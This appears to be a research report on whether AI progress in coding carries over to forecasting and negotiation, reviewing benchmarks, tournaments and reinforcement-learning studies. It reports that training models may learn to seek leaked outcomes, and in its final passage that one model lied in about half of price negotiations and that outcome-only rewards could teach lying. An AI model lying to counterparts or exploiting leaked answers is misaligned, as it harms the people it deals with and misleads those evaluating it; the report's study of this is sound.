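Gains in code might also carry over indirectly, because a model that is very good at code and mathematics could do AI research and discover better ways to train models at everything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that this will happen soon. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

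Patel's argument starts with mathematics, where models went from failing high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving Navier–Stokes in 2026. They have been best at well-defined problems and have shown little sign of inventing new fields or asking deep questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and can run an experiment to find out. Persistence and wide knowledge might therefore achieve more there than in mathematics.

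AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. But well-defined tasks are only part of AI research. Owen and Bye found that models were much worse than people at inventing training techniques, which are also expensive to test.

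*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, including video editing. Its argument depends on learning methods being general, not on coding skill carrying over directly to such work. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at producing text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many fields.

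Cindy Wu objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that general measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts unfamiliar text or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also cites a pretraining study he helped fund, which found that better data had contributed more to progress since 2019 than better model designs. Much of that improvement came from better filtering and artificial data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field.

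This answers the objection better for pretraining than for the later stages. Barber and Denain found that companies that build training environments need experts in other fields. Even a better learning method needs something to learn from. Reasoning models can work on a legal problem today, but somebody must decide what counts as a good lease before a model can practise drafting one.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI makes AI research more efficient, which produces still better AI, without a large increase in computing power or real-world data. Erdil sees a 10% to 20% chance that, within the next three years, this loop produces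 years of progress in months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil has also underestimated AI before. In Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines*, Erdil admitted that predictions made in November 2023 were too pessimistic about mathematics, where work is easy to check. That error is a reason to take Patel's forecast for AI research more seriously, but a weaker reason to expect the same speed in work that is hard to check.

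In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts part of Patel's premise but not the conclusion. Lambert expects models to surpass people within a few years at programming the large computer systems that train AI. This would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the resulting models "dramatically different in nature." On that view, other skills could still depend on someone having a good idea for how to train them, even if models become superhuman engineers.

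### Skills nobody trains directly

If the deep reading is right, a skill that no company works on should improve at about the same pace as models in general. A foundation that paid for a forecasting tool would get one a little sooner, but the next general model might soon surpass it. If the contingent reading is right, such a skill improves only as far as it overlaps with skills that companies pay for. Forecasting would gain from better research and data analysis, and negotiation from better conversation, but each would eventually need practice of its own to improve further. Even in that case, Epoch AI expects companies to keep improving models in all areas as long as growth and investment let them pay for each skill.

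If Patel's forecast is right, the reasons for coding's lead will matter for less time than if Erdil's is. Neglected skills could remain poor until AI can do AI research, and then nearly all of them would improve within a few years. A negotiation tool funded now would be useful for perhaps three or four years before general models caught up, which might still be valuable if important negotiations take place in that time. On Erdil's timetable, the same funding could make a difference for a decade or more, and funders would need to know whether the tool most lacked a way to check its output, buyers or data.

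The experiments support a view between the deep and contingent readings. Practice in checkable subjects often improves other skills, but the amount varies with the model, the training method and the skill. None of the experiments measured forecasts of real events or the outcomes of negotiations, so we can only guess how much either would improve from such practice. Forecasting is easier to investigate than negotiation, because events eventually settle the questions and developers have built forecasting systems on general models.

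## What each explanation predicts for forecasting tools, and what has happened

A forecasting tool estimates the probability of a future event, such as a cut in interest rates next month. Most tools consist of a general language model and a scaffold, a program that guides the model's research and combines several of its answers. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one tool whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computation, it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources.

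### The predictions

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, without anyone's judgment, so forecasting meets Jason Wei's condition of objective truth better than most professional work does. It does badly on speed and noise, because the answer may take months to arrive and a good forecast can still turn out wrong. If coding advanced first because code is easy to check, AI should get good at forecasting later than at coding but sooner than at law, starting with questions that resolve within weeks.

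If customers' money matters most, forecasting tools should advance first in finance, where a trader can profit directly from a slightly better forecast. Much of the money in forecasting is recent. Astral Codex Ten describes 2026 as the year when prediction markets, where people bet on events, grew from an obscure hobby into an industry worth billions of dollars. If demand drives progress, forecasting tools should have improved little before then.

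The public-code explanation suggests that forecasting tools will progress slowly, because they have less public data to learn from. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, while *SWE-RL* drew on 24 million accepted code changes. A resolved question may also record little more than a series of probabilities and an outcome.

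If coding advanced first because AI developers use coding tools themselves, they should also neglect forecasting, because they can build a language model without knowing who will win an election. The best forecasting tools should then come from small companies that use their own forecasts to trade. But if skills carry over from code and mathematics, forecasting should improve with each new general model even if nobody works on it.

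### How many questions a fair comparison needs

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.22. The ten-point error therefore raises the average score by 0.01 per question.

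Luck has a much larger effect on any one question. The worse forecaster loses by 0.07 when the event happens but wins by 0.13 when it doesn't, which is 30% of the time. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.092, so it takes about 340 resolved questions for an average gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. Even with that many, a comparison would miss the difference about half the time. If $p$ is the true chance and $d$ is the forecaster's error, the number of questions needed is

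$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Halving the error to five points raises the number to about 1,340. The formula also assumes the questions are independent. A single swing in opinion can decide many questions about one election, so 30 of them contain much less information than 30 questions about unrelated events.

This noise slows training but doesn't bias it. Stating the true probability gives the best average Brier score, so over enough questions, training rewards doing so. Random grading errors had a similar effect in Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments, where a model could tolerate many of them.

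### Replaying the past

Developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. They give the model only information from before a chosen date, ask for a forecast and score it immediately. The model can try the same question many times, much as it can retry a bug fix.

This works only if the model has no access to the outcome. The outcome may be in its pretraining data, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to answer as if the outcome were unknown. The safest remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's release.

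Later information can also leak in through search, for example from an undated page or an old article that someone has since updated. To guard against this, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had a language model check the remaining pages for hints of the outcome.

Strict filters can leave a model with poor evidence. In one of the test runs that Afifi and colleagues published, a model forecast whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected several pages, and the model's notes still listed, as an uncertainty, whether Trump would change approach "if elected 2024". The model put the chance of a meeting at 20%, no meeting took place, and the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. A reward based only on that outcome would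 have encouraged research that was two years out of date.

Leaks do more harm in training than in testing, because a model rewarded for finding them may learn to look for them. They also make impressive results hard to trust. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952, but its results did not hold up on other questions. Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results.

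Practice questions are also scarce because they must be about recent events. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model released in July 2025 on 1,028 events from the following seven months. Afifi and colleagues had 2,113 training questions. When developers move to a newer model, its training data may already include the outcomes of many of those events, so they have to collect new questions.

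### Results against people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In early 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

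It seems to have happened sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. This result doesn't prove that they are equal, and the institute notes that many of the systems' confidence intervals overlap substantially. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on the data-series questions in May.

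Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions both teams answer. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots get the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' forecasts.

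| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, on a geometric average. A 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less.

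The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be about six points in either team's favour. The change since spring is also well within chance, but the improvement since mid-2025 is not. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places when Wilson ranked everyone individually, down from nine in spring.

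Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville credits the bots' progress largely to thorough research. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters often rely on judgement instead because this kind of analysis would take too long.

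### Old rivals, easy questions and borrowed prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objections are sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and compares them with today's systems by statistically adjusting for how hard each question was. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better.

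The Metaculus results are a partial answer, since its professional forecasters are current and can consult each other. Good Judgment cited the professionals' "large margin" over the bots as evidence for its position, but in both 2026 seasons the margin was too small to distinguish from chance.

Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions are too easy. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and answering it depends much more on a climate database than on judgement about an unfamiliar crisis. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly sure of the answers before any system made a forecast.

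The market prices cause a harder problem, because ForecastBench shows them to forecasters. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who just submitted the price shown would score 70.9, on an index where always saying 50% scores 50. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

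Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both seem to have added some information to the market price they had seen. But once Dominus allowed for the 527 entries tested, none was clearly better than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price is a demanding standard because it is ten days newer than the one forecasters see.

Cassi openly uses market prices. Bastani and colleagues explain that when Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. This step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half the superforecasters' lead at the time. The Financial Times tested another AI system on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, and Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily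 on market-based trackers."

People sometimes do better than prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). In Iowa, the forecasters narrowly favoured the winner, while the market favoured the loser. But 16 races in one election are far too few to show a lasting advantage.

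Copying market odds hardly matters to someone who wants the best available probability on a question with a busy market, but a ministry asking about something nobody is betting on needs a tool that can forecast from the evidence alone.

### What general models contribute

In the first four seasons of Metaculus's bot tournaments, which began in 2024, the choice of general model mattered more than anything a bot's maker added. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots using a single prompt to a leading model could finish in the top five. Scaffolds became more important in late 2025, when the five best bots using them beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the review estimates that a good scaffold gives a bot the equivalent of about nine months of model progress.

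Extra reasoning also helped. For the spring results, Metaculus ran eight models at both ordinary and higher reasoning settings, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 without it. On ForecastBench, a simple system from xAI matched Cassi's more elaborate one in early 2026. The xAI system used a preview version of Grok 4.20 with ordinary search and programming tools, and averaged eight answers.

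According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), its bot tournaments pay out $175,000 a year in total, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring. This is evidence against the idea that forecasting needed its own large source of money. The hobbyists could build such good bots because AI companies had already spent billions of dollars on the general models they used. Demand may therefore have driven progress in forecasting, but it was mostly demand for other uses of AI.

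Forecasting also improved without a large archive of past forecasts to learn from. The much larger archive of news, history and statistics that models read in pretraining probably helped instead. Because companies changed many parts of their models at once, this evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from practice in code and mathematics.

### What training on outcomes adds

Outcome training applies RLVR to forecasting. The model makes a forecast, and its reward depends on what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real questions and 90,000 artificial ones, each with news articles from before the prediction date. The best system combined seven training runs and had a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than much larger models of the time. In simulated betting on Polymarket, it made $52, a 10% return.

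The reported gains vary widely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says two early studies improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report a 27% improvement for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then beat a Qwen model seven times its size. These percentages depend on how weak the model was before training, so they are a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a leading model.

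Both early studies and *Future-as-Label* either gave the model its evidence or mainly trained it to interpret evidence. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air to do its own research. The model searched a dated news archive, read articles and made forecasts for each event on several dates, so one outcome could be used to score several attempts. On new events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many questions had several possible answers, and this version of the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs higher than the yes-or-no version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, had a Brier score of 0.624 with the same tools.

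Ye and colleagues then measured the benefits of better research and better judgement about probabilities separately. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, even for models from other companies. With identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model beat the untrained one by 0.035 even with no articles, so part of what it learned was probably a better sense of how often such events happen.

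The usual form of RLVR can make forecasts overconfident, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event's true chance is 70%, and a model forecasts 75% in one attempt and 85% in another. The 85% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.04 if the event happens and worse by 0.16 if it doesn't, so the 75% forecast scores better on average, as it should. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so the 85% forecast gets the higher average reward because the event usually happens.

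When Ye and colleagues removed this division, the model's probabilities became significantly more accurate, while its choice of the most likely answer hardly changed. The distortion may help explain the drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100% that *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns about in models trained on outcomes. A method that works well with code tests can therefore fail on uncertain events even when every outcome is recorded correctly.

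The model was also still much less accurate than the market after training. On a geometric average, the probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from about half of what traders gave to about two thirds.

Afifi and colleagues go further, claiming that their small trained model beat every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Opus on the same 265 questions. That gap is too small to matter, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have earned. The market price scored 0.189. In separate tests where models could see the price, their forecasts all moved close to it, and none reliably beat it.

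The conditions were unusually hard because Afifi and colleagues chose questions that traders considered undecided, allowed at most three searches, and filtered the results strictly. The scores therefore don't measure how well the best tools forecast with full access to the web. The training did make a cheap model more dependable. The share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%, and its calibration error fell by 31%. Each forecast cost about one cent, compared with 24 cents for Opus.

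So far, outcome training has mostly brought small or older models up to the level of newer general ones. None of these studies applied it to one of the strongest models, where the gain could be smaller. Developers of forecasting tools are starting to combine outcome-trained models with general ones. In July, Torchcast, a company that uses its own trained models alongside commercial ones, took the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data-series questions.

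### Trading and the limits of demand

Some signs suggest that finance is ahead, as the demand explanation predicts. Astral Codex Ten reports that a Preseen bot beat every human in a Metaculus tournament devoted to finance. One company founder told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. These founders were describing their own products, and people whose bots lost money had less reason to talk about them.

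Finance also has plentiful data and quick results, so we can't tell how much of its lead is due to money. Trading profits may not indicate better judgement, because a bot can check hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts, while an equally accurate person would find only a few. The Kalshi founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made the easy profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

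Traders also have reason to keep good methods secret, whereas programmers have published millions of useful examples of code. Demand from traders could therefore produce excellent forecasts that do little to help others build forecasting tools.

### Weather as a comparison

Weather forecasting shows what AI can do when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. Within a few days of a forecast, instruments around the world record what happened. The ERA5 archive from Europe's main weather centre reconstructs global conditions for every hour since 1940. Forecasters can also measure how far off a forecast was. A hurricane forecast that misses by 80 kilometres scores better than one that misses by 200, and forecasters can score each storm many times.

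Google DeepMind has trained a hurricane model on records of this kind. The US National Hurricane Center began using it in 2025, and the model predicted storm paths especially well that season.

This fits the checking and data explanations equally well, because weather forecasting has both easy checking and plentiful data. The physics of the atmosphere also stays the same from year to year, while a new party or a change in the law can make old elections a poor guide to the next one. More scored questions would probably help AI forecast politics, but politics would still be less regular than weather.

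Some events may also be too uncertain for AI to forecast much better than people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose prediction Astral Codex Ten quotes, don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human forecasters are already close to the limit. If an event's true chance is 70%, nobody can average a Brier score below 0.21 on questions like it, however good their research. A tie between bots and superforecasters could mean that both are near that limit or that AI is about to overtake people. The next few seasons should help show which is true.

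### Distant, rare and conditional questions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. Governments often need forecasts of events that are decades away or very unlikely, or of how a policy would change an outcome. All the explanations for coding's lead predict slower progress on these forecasts.

Forecasts that look decades ahead can't be scored in time to guide training. Training on past events doesn't solve this, because practising ten-year forecasts would require a model that knew nothing about the past ten years. Few such questions have resolved, and a trader has little reason to tie up money until 2040. When Alexander put the question about colds to Preseen's tool, it gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake.

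Comparing forecasts of rare events also takes far more questions. Alexander asked both tools about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. If Preseen's figure is right, the formula above implies that FutureSearch's error would reach two standard errors only after about 2,400 independent questions of the same kind. The difference could still matter to someone deciding whether to spend money on such a treaty.

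A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. If the condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions and AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

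Policy advice also requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a tool correctly forecasts that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. The opposition may win because the economy is already weak, in which case its victory would be a sign of the recession and not a cause. To find the effect of the election, the tool would have to compare futures that start from the same economy and differ only in who wins, but only one of those futures will happen.

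The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, which gives them the real distribution of outcomes to compare with an AI's forecasts. This makes causal forecasts as easy to score as code, at least within the game. Nobody yet knows whether a model that gets good at forecasting in Freeciv would also be better at judging the effects of a real policy.

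AI progress is a partial exception to the lack of demand for forecasts, because AI companies and their critics badly want to predict it. Even so, Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but years of errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters do worse when the past is a poor guide.

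## What each explanation predicts for negotiation tools

Negotiation tools include agents that bargain for someone, advisers that help one side prepare, and mediators that look for a deal both sides can accept. They are harder to score than forecasting tools because nothing shows whether two parties could have reached a better deal in the way that an election result shows whether a forecast was right.

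Negotiation involves several kinds of work, though, and a program can check some of them. Take a city and a bus company that are negotiating a contract:

| Part of the work | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding trades | Whether another package would suit both sides better, if it knows what each side wants | Whether the two sides described their priorities honestly |
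| Drafting terms | Whether the contract includes the agreed fares and routes | Whether a clause will hold up in a dispute years later |
| Modelling the other side | Whether a guess about the company's lowest price was right, if the company later reveals it | The same guess, if the company keeps its lowest price secret |
| Winning trust | Whether each side says it trusts the tool | Whether the tool deserves that trust |
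| Judging the deal | How many points each side scored on a fixed scale | Whether the scale measured what mattered to them |

### A bargain that a program can score

Suppose A and B are negotiating over two issues. A values the first at 8 and the second at 2, while B values them at 3 and 7. If they split both issues equally, A gets 4 + 1 and B gets 1.5 + 3.5, or 5 each. If A takes all of the first issue and B takes all of the second, A gets 8 and B gets 7. A program could quickly find this trade and confirm that no other deal has a higher total.

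It can do so only because it has all four values, which real negotiators often hide. A mediating program might take the values each side reports, look for the most valuable trade, and then adjust it so that both sides get the same score. If both are honest, A gives up one eleventh of the first issue and each side gets about 7.3. But if A claims to value the issues at 6 and 4, the program gives A one eleventh of the second issue instead. The program calculates a score of 6.4 for each side, but A really gets 8.2 and B gets 6.4.

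A better program can't fully solve this problem. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their limits secret, no voluntary, self-financing procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the best models left some gains unclaimed.

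People also misjudge what they want, or change their minds. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), participants played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The sellers divided 100 points among four issues, such as avoiding a refund and getting a bad review removed, and could earn a bonus for achieving what they had said mattered most. When they stated their priorities again afterward, the average rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. Some sellers may have answered carelessly, but a tool that pursued the first set of priorities would probably have disappointed others.

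Negotiators also don't see the deal they missed. If A and B split everything equally, they get 5 each and may never learn that they could have had 8 and 7. Negotiators can't start over the way a coding model can restore the broken program and try another repair, because the other side remembers the first attempt.

### The predictions

If easy checking matters most, AI should get good at simulated bargaining first, because researchers can set each side's values and calculate the score. It should improve later at real disputes, where nobody knows the values for certain.

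If commercial demand matters most, progress should come first in procurement, sales and shopping. A retailer that saves 1% on its supplies can calculate what a negotiating agent is worth. Peace talks are much more important, but few foreign ministries are looking to buy software to conduct them.

The data explanation predicts slow progress in almost every kind of negotiation, because companies and governments keep their negotiations confidential. Price haggling is a partial exception. Bergemann and colleagues mention a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, where buyers and sellers exchange offers through the site. Even those records show only what people offered, not the most a buyer would have paid.

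AI developers rarely negotiate at work, so their own use of AI should do little to improve negotiation tools. But if general ability carries over to negotiation, models should get better at it even when nobody trains them for it.

### Tournaments with known payoffs

Researchers were building negotiating programs long before there was much of a market for them. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a contest that has run since 2010 and attracted more than 850 participants. The organizers can score each program using a fixed set of payoffs. In 2022, Meta's researchers built an AI that played the board game Diplomacy at a human level, which required it to negotiate with six other players. Both examples fit the checking explanation, since these games have clear scores and few paying customers.

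Language models made it possible to hold such contests in ordinary English. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for agents that ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The researchers scored how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, what impression the agent left, and how quickly it reached a deal.

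Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and so did better overall in the lease and job negotiations. But warm agents got less out of the deals they completed, while dominant agents got more. The score a company used in training would therefore affect what kind of negotiator it produced. Rewarding only the price in completed deals would favour dominant agents, even if they lost many deals by pushing too hard.

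A negotiator can be friendly without conceding quickly. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, giving each model a secret limit on what it could pay or accept. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost and then came down. It captured 77% of the available value and closed nearly 96% of the possible deals. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but got the worst prices and the lowest deal rate.

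General language models don't always beat older, specialized programs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a study partly by a freight company's AI lab, compared the two at negotiating shipping prices. Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to leading ones.

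### Training a model to haggle

Simulated bargaining also suits RLVR. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from another language model. Its reward for a completed deal was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ is the seller's cost and $P$ is the price. If the budget is $50, the cost $30 and the price $35, the buyer captures $15 of the $20 available and scores 0.75. Walking away scores zero, and offering more than the budget scores −1. The grader knows both limits, although the buyer sees only its own.

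The model first learned to make very low opening offers, then made them so low that many sellers refused to deal. It then learned to concede just enough, and finally to keep a seller talking while it pressed for a lower price. With a budget of $56 for one beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and ended at $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

The table below compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, when each bargained with two sellers. The value available in each negotiation counts as 1. The sellers' shares are approximate because they are calculated as the share of deals completed minus the buyer's average reward.

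| Seller | Buyer | Deals completed | Buyer's average share | Seller's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as in training | Trained model | 92% | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, as in training | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained model | 75% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 0.18 | 0.73 |

When buying from the familiar seller, the trained model got more than GPT-5.4 did, and all of the extra gain came out of the seller's share. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained model still got more for itself but reached fewer deals, so the two sides together got less. The reward gave no credit for the seller's gains. When Liu and colleagues told a seller to plead desperately for a higher price, the trained buyer still took about 70% of the available value.

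Training did benefit both sides in one way, by raising the Qwen model's rate of completed deals with the familiar seller from 73% to 92%. But a price negotiation has no hidden trade like the one between A and B. Once a deal is possible, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, so this kind of practice can't teach a model to find trades that benefit both sides.

Training on a checkable result can also go badly if the score is poorly designed. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation raised the smaller model's share as a buyer from 22.4% to 40.8%, but reinforcement learning lowered it to 20.4%. The outcome part of the reward was zero both when the model sensibly walked away and when it accepted a deal that lost money. Accepting a deal could therefore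 never lower that part of the score, so the model learned to close deals too readily. Liu and colleagues avoided this with their −1 penalty, and their model almost never exceeded its budget.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later trained an AI seller to deal with several buyers at once. Leading general models tended to concentrate on whoever made the highest early bid, while the trained seller tested the other buyers to find out who could pay more. It kept its advantage against buyers with unfamiliar bargaining styles and budgets. The freight study suggests that such skills may not carry over to different market conditions. Its reinforcement-learning agent beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce instead, and the agent had to compete for their business, the share of negotiations in which it found a match fell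 from 62% to 16%.

### Whether the gains hold with people

Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against other language models, so their results don't show how it would do against people. The best comparison with people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5, a general model, negotiated with business students finishing a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the available value and the students 39.7%.

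GPT-5 did less well in 40 negotiations over a job offer, where salary was only one of several issues. It got 46.2% and the students got 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had just had extra coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had a scaffold that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round.

These shares don't show whether GPT-5 helped the students find better trades. In another job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues measured the total value both sides gained. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96% of the maximum, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of students. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80% without the scaffold and 90% with it. This is good evidence that some models can find trades when the payoffs are fixed and the other side is a copy of the same model. A person might be less willing to reveal their priorities or to trust the model's account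 of its own.

Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge, which they checked against human ratings, to identify lies in negotiations between models. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about 50% of price negotiations and 23% of negotiations with several issues. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. If the same is true in training, a reward based only on the final deal could teach a model to lie.

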